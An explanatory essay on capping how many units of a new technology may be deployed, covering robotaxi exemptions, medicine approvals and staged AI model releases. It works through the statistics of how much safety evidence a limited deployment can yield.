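# Limiting How Many Are Deployed: Quantity Caps as Safety Regulation and Why Developers Resist Them

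## What a quantity limit is and what regulators use it for

A quantity limit, or cap, is a rule or agreement that temporarily restricts how many units, users or uses of a technology there may be. Governments and companies use caps when a new product seems ready to leave testing but nobody has watched it in ordinary use for long. Under US law, a manufacturer may sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that do not meet every federal safety standard if it can show that they are as safe as compliant vehicles and that the exemption is in the public interest, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's announcement *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Streamlines Exemption Process*. Limits on AI models can be far tighter. In June 2026, about 20 companies could use OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported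 that the US government had approved their participation.

The vehicle limit counts machines and comes from a statute, while the AI limit counted customers and came from a request. The two also differ in duration. A vehicle exemption of this kind can last two years, whereas OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported, thirteen days after the preview began.

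### How a cap differs from other safety rules

Most safety regulation doesn't limit the number of units. Medicines are the usual example of yes-or-no approval. *Hurdles and delays in access to anti-cancer drugs in Europe*, a review of how cancer medicines reach patients, describes marketing authorisation as either granted or not granted. Once it is granted, the company may generally sell as much as doctors will prescribe. A cap falls between approval and refusal, because it allows the product but keeps it scarce.

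A performance standard sets what each unit must do, such as how well a car must brake or how much its driver must be able to see behind it, and a manufacturer whose design passes may build any number of them. Regulators sometimes use a cap in place of a standard that does not yet fit the technology. The robotaxi company Zoox builds a car that does not meet parts of eight federal standards, including those for brakes, rear visibility and windshield wiping, and NHTSA granted it a temporary exemption from them in July 2026. The agency is rewriting many of its standards to account for automated vehicles. Once it finishes, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, individual exemptions may no longer be necessary, and the cap that comes with them would lose its purpose too.

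Other rules restrict the place, the kind of use or the kind of user. NHTSA earlier gave Zoox permission for research and demonstration but forbade it to carry paying passengers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Mythos and Fable, two models made by the AI company Anthropic, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the effect as essentially a forced withdrawal from the market. Although the ban set no quantity cap, it was harsher than most caps would have been. Actual limits often combine these types. The GPT-5.6 preview restricted both the number of customers and which customers could have access. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access one customer at a time.

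### What regulators want from a cap

The most obvious purpose of a quantity cap is to limit harm. If a car has a flaw that nobody found in testing, 2,500 copies of it will injure fewer people than 250,000. Much of the appeal is that a cap gives some protection even against faults nobody has thought of, which a performance standard cannot address.

Regulators can also use a cap to help gather evidence. NHTSA had already concluded that Zoox's car was as safe as one that met the waived standards. But its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. The agency therefore required extra reports from Zoox on crashes and inappropriate stops, and it plans to adjust the conditions based on how the vehicles behave.

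OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it wanted to learn whether its safeguards, which block dangerous requests about hacking and biology, would also interfere with legitimate work. Twenty trusted companies can probably answer that reasonably well, but they are poorly suited to showing what a determined attacker would do. OpenAI relied on automated attacks and outside testers to learn that.

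In both cases the evidence comes from a duty or a plan to observe, not from the cap itself. A second federal vehicle cap, found in govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, shows this. A low-volume manufacturer may make or import up to 325 exempt replica cars a year, and it must send the government an annual report with the number and description of the cars and a list of the standards from which they are exempt. A regulator could learn very little from these reports about how safely the cars drive.

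The remaining purpose of a cap is to gain time to respond. Morrison said that NHTSA could pull the Zoox exemption if it saw major safety issues. That threat is credible while a few thousand cars are carrying passengers, but would be much less so once a city had rearranged its transport around them. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI had a rapid-response process for reproducing and fixing new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and such fixes are more useful before most users have access.

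Sometimes regulators need time to write the rules. NHTSA is backing a three-year, $5 million project to develop the first performance standards for automated vehicles. In AI, the gap between the technology and its rules was shorter and more awkward. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a broader release (Fortune, 2026), but GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework was.

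The goals of limiting harm and gathering evidence conflict when a regulator sets the cap. Five cars will injure almost nobody, but they will also produce almost no evidence about safety. A fleet large enough to reveal a rare fault is also large enough for that fault to injure people, so a regulator who wants the evidence has to accept some of that risk.

### The four choices in every limit

Every cap has a unit of count, a level, an exit rule and a person or body who decides. The exit rule sets when the limit rises, stays the same or turns into a withdrawal. A robotaxi bill in Washington, D.C., illustrates these choices because its sponsor changed some of them between drafts. The revised version would have allowed 200 vehicles per operator and 800 across the city (Rogers, 2026, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). A council committee voted the bill down on 12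 November 2026 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

The effect of a cap depends on the unit it counts. The D.C. bill counted vehicles in deployment. The federal exemption counts vehicles sold in any 12-month period, so a manufacturer that used its full allowance for two years could have 5,000 on the road by the end. Neither count measures how much the vehicles are driven, and Rogers estimates that perhaps a third or more of a robotaxi fleet is out of service at any given time for charging, cleaning and maintenance. Counting the companies that use an AI model is an even rougher measure of use, since one might have ten employees using it and another a hundred thousand.

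The level of a cap is often hard to trace to a calculation. The federal figure of 2,500 is the same for a car that is usually parked and for a robotaxi that drives all day. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that on the day OpenAI announced its preview for around 20 organisations, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Claude Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. It is hard to see a common formula behind the two numbers, though the models and their customers may have differed enough to justify a factor of five.

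The D.C. drafts differed on the exit rule. Under the original bill, the city's transport department could raise the cap by regulation after approving an operator's plan for expansion. The revision removed that route, so any increase would have needed a new law, and no agency could have raised the cap in response to good safety data. The Zoox exemption is more flexible. It runs until 31 July 2028, and Zoox may apply for a renewal (NHTSA, 2026). During that period, NHTSA will issue Operational Authorizations and may expand them as the driving system matures, using its own judgement about how much expansion is warranted.

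A statute usually makes clear who decides. Congress set the ceiling for vehicle exemptions, and the Secretary of Transportation grants or refuses them below it. For GPT-5.6, the participants disagreed about who made the decision. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed to the June order, which rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. OpenAI presented the limit as a step it had taken at the government's request. The company was formally free to ignore that request, but its objections to the arrangement and Altman's memo suggest that it did not feel especially free to do so.

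The same four choices look quite different in medicine, where regulators rely on two other tools. Conditional approval allows a company to sell a medicine on incomplete evidence but requires it to supply the rest later. Post-market surveillance means collecting and analyzing safety data after a product is on sale.

| Instrument | Unit counted | Level | Exit rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
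| Fleet cap (US vehicle exemption) | Vehicles sold in any 12 months | 2,500 | Expiry after at most two years; renewal on reapplication | Secretary of Transportation, below a ceiling in statute |
| Conditional approval (EU medicines) | None; approval covers a defined group of patients | Usually no sales ceiling | Yearly renewal; standard approval once the company has supplied the missing data | European Commission, on the European Medicines Agency's advice |
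| Post-market surveillance (medicines) | None; regulators and companies collect reports of harm | No ceiling | No cap to lift; findings can lead to new warnings or withdrawal | Medicines regulator |
| Staged AI access (GPT-5.6 preview) | Customer companies | About 20 | Broad release unless further testing raised concerns | OpenAI, at the government's request |

Only the fleet cap and the AI preview are true numerical caps. Conditional approval limits exposure indirectly, by restricting which medicines qualify. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the scientific application and the practical arrangements* (2016), the approval is valid for one year at a time, the studies behind it may be smaller or shorter than usual, and the company must finish existing studies or start new ones. Only medicines for life-threatening or seriously debilitating diseases, rare diseases, or public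 health emergencies qualify. Rare diseases have so few patients that the effect is close to a cap, but an emergency vaccine could go to most of a population under the same type of approval.

Surveillance belongs in the comparison because it can supply evidence without restricting use, and because a regulator without it would have little basis for renewing a conditional approval or raising a cap. European regulators have also explored adaptive licensing, which is closer to a fleet cap. A medicine starts with a small group of patients and reaches more of them as data come in. *Accelerating development, registration and access to medicines for rare diseases* describes it as a "graded, tightly-managed market entry". The regulator still chooses the kind of patient, however, and the number depends on how many such patients there are.

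### Exposure and the two kinds of harm

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, counted in miles, patients, requests or similar units. A cap works by reducing exposure, even though the cap itself may count something else. For many harms the relation is simple:

expected harm = rate × exposure

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,500 robotaxis each drive 40,000 miles in a year and average one injury crash per million miles. Their total exposure is 100 million miles, so the expected number of injury crashes is 100. With 250 cars it would be 10. Harm is additive when its expected total grows in proportion to exposure, as it does in the standard case of ordinary road crashes.

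Harm grows in proportion to the size of the fleet only if the rate of harm per car stays the same. If the cars share a software fault, ten times as many might do much more than ten times the harm. One robotaxi that stalls in traffic is a nuisance, but several hundred stalling at once could block every ambulance in a district.

The formula also fails for single-event harm, which is harm so large that one occurrence matters more than the number of units deployed. Suppose each customer of an AI model has one chance in a thousand of using it to release malicious software that spreads by itself through hospitals and power companies. The first release does nearly all the damage, so the risk depends mainly on the probability of at least one release. If the customers act independently, that probability is 1 − 0.999ⁿ for n customers. With a million customers, a release is practically certain. With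 10,000, the probability is still above 99.99 percent, so the public is hardly safer, even though the formula gives a hundredfold reduction in expected releases, from 1,000 to 10. With 20 customers, the probability falls to about 2 percent, but that may still be far too high for a disaster of that size, and the victims need not be customers. If the danger is that somebody steals the model from its developer, the number of customers may hardly matter.

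A cap may contain a great deal of harm or almost none, so much of the case for it depends on how much safety information the limited deployment yields. Zoox applied for its exemption, cap included. OpenAI accepted its own cap but wrote in the same announcement that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. The companies probably responded differently partly because Zoox's cap replaced a prohibition, while OpenAI's replaced an open release. That doesn't establish whether developers object mainly because some users go without or because they lose revenue and fall behind competitors.

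## How much a small deployment can show: the statistics

When a capped deployment runs for a year without a serious accident, how much a regulator learns depends on how many accidents an unsafe product would have caused in the same amount of use. If an unsafe product would probably have caused none, the clean record is very weak evidence of safety.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of harm in one exposure, say one patient taking a new medicine, and let n be the number of exposures. If the exposures are independent, the chance that none of them causes harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

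(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If no harm occurs in n independent exposures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The bound is the highest rate still compatible with the data at that confidence level.

Suppose nobody in a trial of 1,708 patients suffers liver failure. The trial had a 95 percent chance of showing at least one case only if the drug causes liver failure in at least about 1 in 570 patients (three divided by 1,708). If the drug causes it in 1 patient in 10,000, the trial had about a 16 percent chance of showing at least one case, and the company would need about 30,000 patients to raise that chance to 95 percent. Even then, one case among 30,000 people could easily be mistaken for coincidence, because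 people also get liver failure without taking the drug.

In classical statistics, "95 percent confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would turn up at most 5 percent of the time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is a weaker claim than a 95 percent probability that the product is safe enough. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate, made before the test, of how likely the product is to be safe enough, and Bayesian methods include one.

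### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, is the best-known use of this arithmetic. It calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers in the United States, which was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. No existing fleet was that large, and Google's had 55 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety through test driving before release, and that pilot deployments might be an essential intermediate step.

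The 12.5 years depend on having only 100 cars. The general calculation is

years needed = miles needed ÷ (vehicles × miles per vehicle per year)

Assuming each vehicle drives 50,000 miles a year, 2,500 vehicles would cover 125 million miles a year and reach 275 million in about 2.2 years. A fleet of 90,000 would get there in about 22 days. A manufacturer that started with no vehicles and sold its full allowance at an even pace over the federal exemption's two years would have about 250 million miles by the end. The federal cap is therefore close, probably by accident, to the size at which a record without deaths would start to be useful evidence of safety. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

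A death-free record is also a harsh test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would fail 95 percent of the time. A fleet half as deadly would still fail 78 percent of the time, and one that cut deaths by 80 percent would fail about 45 percent of the time. A fleet that fails can keep driving and pass later, but one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 580 million.

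The human fatality rate also varies by year and by state. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, almost the same as RAND's figure, but the rate was 1.38 in 2021. State rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A fleet would have to drive about 640 million miles without a death to show that it matches Rhode Island's rate, and about 190 million to show that it matches New Mexico's. A regulator who applies the national rate to a fleet confined to one or two cities may therefore be badly wrong, even apart from chance.

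### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

Most real fleets will have some crashes. The regulator then has to judge whether there are more or fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Statistical power is the probability that a study or deployment of a given size detects a difference of a given size. Let R be the new technology's rate divided by the baseline rate, and let E be the number of events that the baseline rate would produce in the same exposure. The E required is about

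E ≈ (z_α + z_β)² / [4(√R − 1)²]

Here z_α depends on how often the regulator will tolerate a false alarm, and z_β on how often it will tolerate missing a real difference. For a one-sided test at 5 percent significance with 80 percent power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842.

The square root of a count of rare, independent events has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the average count. That square root should be near √E at the baseline rate and near √(R × E) at the new technology's rate. The test works well enough when these two values differ by at least (z_α + z_β) × ½, and solving for E gives the formula.

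Detecting a doubling (R = 2) takes about 9 expected events. Suppose human drivers would average 9 crashes and the regulator acts at 15 or more. A fleet as safe as human drivers would reach 15 by chance about 4 percent of the time. A fleet twice as dangerous would average 18 crashes and reach 15 about 79 percent of the time.

Detecting a 20 percent reduction (R = 0.8) requires about 139 expected events because the two predictions are so close. Kalra and Paddock's slightly different approximation requires about 124 expected deaths, which is still more than 11 billion miles, or 518 years of driving for their 100 cars.

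By the time the test can reliably detect a doubled crash rate, the fleet will have had about 18 crashes, nine more than human drivers would have had. Capping the fleet at a smaller size spreads those nine extra crashes over a longer period without reducing their number. This helps mainly because fewer further crashes happen while reports arrive and officials decide what to do.

To convert events into miles, the regulator needs a crash rate that counts crashes the same way it counts the fleet's. Human crash statistics often count each crash once, whereas a robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash. Waymo gives the example of two human drivers who each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has done as well as each driver, but it would look twice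 as bad if the regulator compared it with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

Counting vehicles avoids the error. Americans drove 3,294 billion miles in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). The National Safety Council (NSC) lists the agency's estimates that 55,620 vehicles were in fatal crashes that year and 3,074,500 were in crashes that injured somebody. That is about 1.7 vehicles in fatal crashes and 93 in injury crashes per 100 million miles. The table applies these rates to a fleet of 2,500 vehicles, each driving 50,000 miles a year.

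| Difference to detect | Events expected at the human rate | Using fatal crashes | Using injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate doubles | 9 | 530 million miles, 4.3 years | 9.6 million miles, 4 weeks |
| Rate halves | 18 | 1.1 billion miles, 8.5 years | 19 million miles, 8 weeks |
| Rate falls by 20 percent | 139 | 8.2 billion miles, 66 years | 149 million miles, 14 months |

The choice of question matters almost as much as the choice of event. Kalra and Paddock note that a regulator who expects self-driving cars to be better than human drivers might be content to know that they are not much worse. If a fleet is half as deadly as human drivers, it would need to drive about 180 million miles to rule out a death rate twice that of human drivers, by the same square-root reasoning. The 2,500 vehicles would cover that in about 18 months. A capped fleet could therefore provide evidence that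 it is not twice as deadly as human drivers, though most people would want stronger reassurance.

When robotaxi crash rates are compared with human ones, the number of crashes in the smaller group limits the evidence. Waymo tested this using 34 of its crashes in which an airbag deployed, over 71.1 million miles. Once the human comparison group had more than 100 million miles, adding more made almost no difference to the uncertainty. This is evidence against the common objection that a few million robotaxi miles are nothing beside the trillions that people drive.

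### What injuries can tell about deaths

Injury crashes are about 55 times as common as fatal ones in these figures, so they provide nearly all the early information. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered only 7.1 million driverless miles. It found an injury-crash rate 80 percent below the human benchmark, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 0.12 fatal crashes over that distance, so the researchers could have learned almost nothing from the absence of a death.

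Atlanta shows the same contrast within one city. Over 5.4 million miles, Waymo reported 86 percent fewer injury crashes and 94 percent fewer airbag crashes than the human benchmark, and both differences were statistically significant. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, and Waymo had none. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 30 percent of the time.

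By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven far enough to provide substantial evidence about serious injuries. The company's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo says it doesn't yet have the miles to test deaths separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have had between four and five fatal crashes over the same distance, too few to detect a reduction much smaller than 80 percent. Most of this evidence comes from the company, but TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study covering roughly 50 million miles, in which the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the distance studied, well above the 139 needed to detect a 20 percent improvement.

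To infer deaths from injuries, a regulator has to make an assumption about severity:

fatal-crash rate = injury-crash rate × share of injury crashes that kill

Halving the number of injury crashes halves the number of fatal ones only if the share of injury crashes that are fatal stays the same. If that share doubles, the number of fatal crashes does not change.

Safety engineers argued about this soon after the RAND study came out. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, since driverless cars would still have the seat belts and airbags that keep crashes from becoming fatal. He estimated that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would then be enough. Thomas (2016), writing under the same title, replied that this held only if the cars encountered the same range and frequency of driving conditions as the human fleet. Thomas seems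 right, and a small fleet would struggle to meet that condition because its operator will usually choose where it drives. Bishop's argument also depends on passengers behaving as before. Among car and light-truck occupants who died in 2024 and whose seat-belt use was known, nearly half had not been wearing one. If passengers buckle up more or less often in a robotaxi than in their own car, the share of crashes that are fatal would change.

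There is good evidence that automation changes the mix of crashes. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 93 percent fewer with pedestrians, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark. This change was probably for the better, since serious-injury crashes were down 95 percent and injury crashes overall were down 82 percent. Another system might shift the mix toward serious crashes. A car that almost never hits anything at low speed but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at 45 miles per hour would have an excellent injury record for quite a while.

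A regulator could extend this logic to every scratch and dent, which are even more common, but robotaxi companies report minor crashes far more completely than human drivers do. The companies must report any contact that causes damage, and in 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Human drivers leave about 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes unreported, according to the NHTSA estimates that Waymo cites. Without a correction, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would seem to have two and a half times as many property-damage crashes and nearly one and a half times as many injury crashes. Data from more miles would make the regulator more confident in this wrong result, because it would reduce the statistical uncertainty without removing the bias.

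Airbag deployments are a reasonable compromise. Human drivers have about 1.6 per million miles on the streets where Waymo operates, so at that rate a fleet would be expected to have nine in less than six million miles. Airbag crashes are also hard to overlook. The airbags in Waymo's cars deploy whether or not anybody is inside, whereas the injury record may look slightly better than it should because an empty robotaxi has no occupant to injure.

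### Many requests from few customers

All the calculations so far assume that each exposure is independent of the others. For an AI model with a handful of customers, that assumption is badly wrong. A bank's employees will send thousands of similar requests, and a flaw that appears only in chemistry questions could stay hidden through all of them. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones actually made. For n observations in groups of m, it is

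effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The correlation ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are. It is 0 if knowing the customer doesn't help predict the outcome, and 1 if all of a customer's requests turn out the same way.

In a hypothetical preview, 20 customers send 50,000 requests each, with ρ = 0.01. The million requests are equivalent to 1,000,000 ÷ 501, or about 2,000, independent ones. If none of them led to serious misuse, the upper bound on the rate of serious misuse would be about 1 in 670, compared with 3 in a million if all the requests were independent. The result is rough, because the formula suits averages better than rare events and nobody can measure ρ well for something that hasn't happened yet, but it's clear that even a small correlation can make the upper bound much higher.

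A longer preview with the same customers would hardly help, because 20 customers with this correlation can supply at most 20 ÷ 0.01 = 2,000 effective observations, however many requests they send. The same million requests from 200 customers would supply about 19,600. Under a cap on the number of customers, variety among them therefore matters much more than how heavily they use the model.

Vehicles have a milder version of the problem. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 90 percent below the human benchmark in San Francisco but 65 percent below it in Los Angeles, so extra miles in one city are weaker evidence about safety in the other than the total distance suggests. Zhao and colleagues point out that the constant-rate model behind RAND's figures assumes an unchanging vehicle in unchanging conditions, while developers keep updating their systems and moving into new places. If a fleet of 2,500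 received a major software update every three months, each version would drive about 31 million miles. Human drivers would have about 29 injury crashes and 0.5 fatal ones over that distance. A regulator could spot a version that doubled the injury rate but would learn almost nothing about deaths.

Restarting the mileage count at every update is probably too strict, since most of the software carries over. Waymo pools miles across releases because splitting them would reduce statistical power, and notes that research on earlier car safety systems commonly did the same. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant failure rate as a first approximation where a separate safety system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, keeps the overall rate steady. Engineers have to judge whether a particular update changes the failure rate, since the mileage can't be used to determine this.

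### Sizing a cap from the harm to detect

A regulator can put these pieces together in six steps. The example is a robotaxi fleet, with an invented allowance for correlation.

1. Choose the harm and the difference that would change the decision. If deaths are too rare to count, choose a commoner event and write down why it should track them. Here the regulator wants to detect a doubling of injury crashes.
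2. Find the human rate for the same kinds of road, with crashes counted in the same way. The national figure is about 0.93 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, though a local one would be better.
3. Calculate the expected events and divide by the rate. Nine events take about 9.6 million miles. For a test that allows no events at all, use three instead of nine.
4. Multiply by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to allow for correlation. If that comes to 2, the fleet needs about 19 million miles.
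5. Divide by the distance each vehicle will cover before the review. Over six months at 25,000 miles each, the answer is about 770 vehicles. Fix the review date and the number of crashes that would trigger action in advance, because checking every week and acting on the worst week produces false alarms.
6. Work out the harm if the product turns out to be as bad as feared. With doubled rates, this fleet would have about 36 injury crashes, against 18 for human drivers, and a little under one fatal crash. If that is too many, a smaller fleet would only take longer to reach the same total. The regulator would have to settle for detecting a larger difference, or ask for other evidence before allowing the vehicles on the road.

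## How safe operation at one stage supports the next

If the first capped fleet does well, the regulator has to decide whether to allow a larger one, which would soon drive more miles than the small one ever did. If 100 cars drive for a year without a mishap, a fleet of 1,000 would cover the same distance in about five weeks. The mishap-free year is also weak evidence, on its own, that the larger fleet's first year will be safe. If the 100 cars covered n miles, the upper bound on their mishap rate is 3/n per mile by the rule of three. At that rate, the larger fleet would have 30 mishaps in the following year.

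Aviation has faced this problem for decades. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, estimate that an aircraft type makes around a thousand test flights before certification, while all the aircraft of that type may make 100 million to a billion flights over their lifetime. They argue that certifiers need only be confident about the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying, and that safe operation in those months then counts as evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how far this reasoning can support confidence in a growing fleet of driverless vehicles.

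### The most pessimistic forecast

Let P be the probability, judged before the vehicles go into service, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. Let T be the amount of mishap-free operation so far, and kT the amount of future operation the regulator is considering.

A system without a dangerous fault gets through any amount of operation. If it has a fault, let x be its chance of getting through T without a mishap. Assuming that mishaps are independent and their rate is constant, its chance of getting through both T and kT is xᵏ⁺¹. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance of no mishap in kT after none in T is

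[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Nobody knows x, so conservative Bayesian inference uses the value between 0 and 1 that makes the fraction smallest. The assessor supplies only the beliefs they can defend, here P, and the method gives the worst result compatible with them. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would need a complete probability distribution over the possible failure rates, most of which would be guesswork.

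If x is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have had a mishap already, so the clean record nearly rules it out. If x is close to 1, the fault causes mishaps so rarely that it hardly matters. The worst case lies in between, and setting the derivative to zero locates it:

(k + 1)P xᵏ + k(1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹ = P

At that point the fraction equals (k + 1)xᵏ. With P = 0.92 and k = 5, x is about 0.692, and the forecast is 6 × 0.692⁵, about 95 percent. A regulator who was 92 percent sure of the system at the start can therefore be 95 percent sure that it will operate for five times as long as it already has without a mishap. That amount, 5T, is the confidence horizon, the amount of future operation for which past safe operation supports a stated probability of no mishap.

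*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) proves that a single value of x is enough. It also warns that a prior can look cautious without being so. For example, an assessor might give a system an even chance of being fault-free and, if it is faulty, treat every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so that a faulty system would fail on half its trips on average. After 1,000 clean trips, this assessor would be 99.95 percent sure of another 1,000, because nearly all faulty systems would have failed early. The worst-case method gives about 83 percent.

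### How growth shortens the horizon

A regulator needs the horizon in months, and that depends on how fast the fleet grows. For a fleet of constant size, the horizon is k times the elapsed time, so with k = 5 two clean months support another ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time. It reaches (k + 1)T when the elapsed time has grown by a factor of √(k + 1), which gives

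horizon = (√(k + 1) − 1) × elapsed time

For k = 5 the multiplier is 1.45, so a clean year supports about 17 more months. This holds for any constant production rate. A fleet that doubles every year does worse because, by the same reasoning, its horizon stays at about 2.6 years however long its record becomes.

Sudden expansion shortens the horizon more. After five years of steady production the horizon is 7.2 years, and opening a second identical factory cuts it to 5.8. In another of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five industrial vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. If the fleet had stayed at five, the horizon would have been ten years, but the expansion cuts it to ten months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. Raising a cap in steps therefore leaves more time to notice trouble.

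Bishop and colleagues also describe a road test that starts with one car. The developer is 80 percent confident that the car causes no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90 percent confidence of no mishap at each step. (The paper's text gives the accepted probability of a mishap as 90 percent, a misprint for 10 percent.) These figures make k = 3, so each vehicle-month without a mishap supports three more. One car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. After that month, the fleet has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 clean vehicle-months, which support another 39. Nine cars would use those up in 4.3 months.

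The example treats the tolerated accident rate as zero. This makes little difference at first, because even 100 vehicle-months at 10,000 kilometres each would add only about one percentage point of risk. A more serious problem is that the first car has no operating record, so at T = 0 the worst-case forecast is just the prior, 80 percent, which is below the developer's own requirement. The total risk over the later steps is still limited. If there is an 80 percent chance that the car has practically no dangerous fault, the chance of a mishap at any point in the test is at most about 20 percent.

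### How much rests on the prior evidence

Bishop and colleagues calculated the P that a regulator needs for a given horizon and level of confidence.

| Future operation as a multiple of past (k) | Horizon as a multiple of elapsed time, steady production | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
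| 5 | 1.45 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 9.05 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

For a future as long as the past, a clean record cuts the assessor's doubt from 18 percent to 5, which gives 95 percent confidence. For a future 100 times as long, it cuts the doubt only from about 5.3 percent to 5. Confidence that reaches far beyond past experience therefore has to come almost entirely from what the assessor believed beforehand. The horizon is also very sensitive to that prior belief, P. With a past record of length T, an assessor whose P is 0.82 rather than 0.92 gets a horizon of T instead of 5T.

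Strong prior evidence can reduce RAND's 275 million miles in the same way. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who is 90 percent sure, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. After 69 million miles without a death, that assessor can be 95 percent sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. This requires the odds to rise from 9:1 to 19:1, or roughly double. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 47 percent chance of covering that distance without a death, against 99 percent for one that is 100 times safer, so a death-free record is enough to double the odds. An assessor who starts only 10 percent sure needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure.

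The saving depends on there being no deaths. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, because a death would be very unlikely if the car were as safe as the assessor thought. The exact number depends heavily on the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible.

A value such as P = 0.92 is hard to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing it on the record of earlier products from the same development process, but they point out that people judge probabilities well mainly when they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts on critical software rarely get such feedback. Even after expensive development and verification, early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy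 the rocket.

A high P is plausible for a driverless truck in a mine, where a simple, separate system can brake for any obstacle. Bishop and colleagues do not expect it for a car sold to millions of people. For such a car, an assessor can claim only that the failure rate is probably below some small bound, and no clean record, however long, can support a better forecast than that bound allows. The developer would need other evidence, such as more simulation, to lower the bound.

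### When the next stage differs from the last

The forecast assumes that mishaps are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, dropped that assumption and found, surprisingly, that worst-case confidence rises to a peak and then falls toward zero as clean tests accumulate. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found the same pattern and attributed it to long runs of easy conditions, in which even a bad system would do well. The decline comes later if the assessor has strong grounds for believing in independence.

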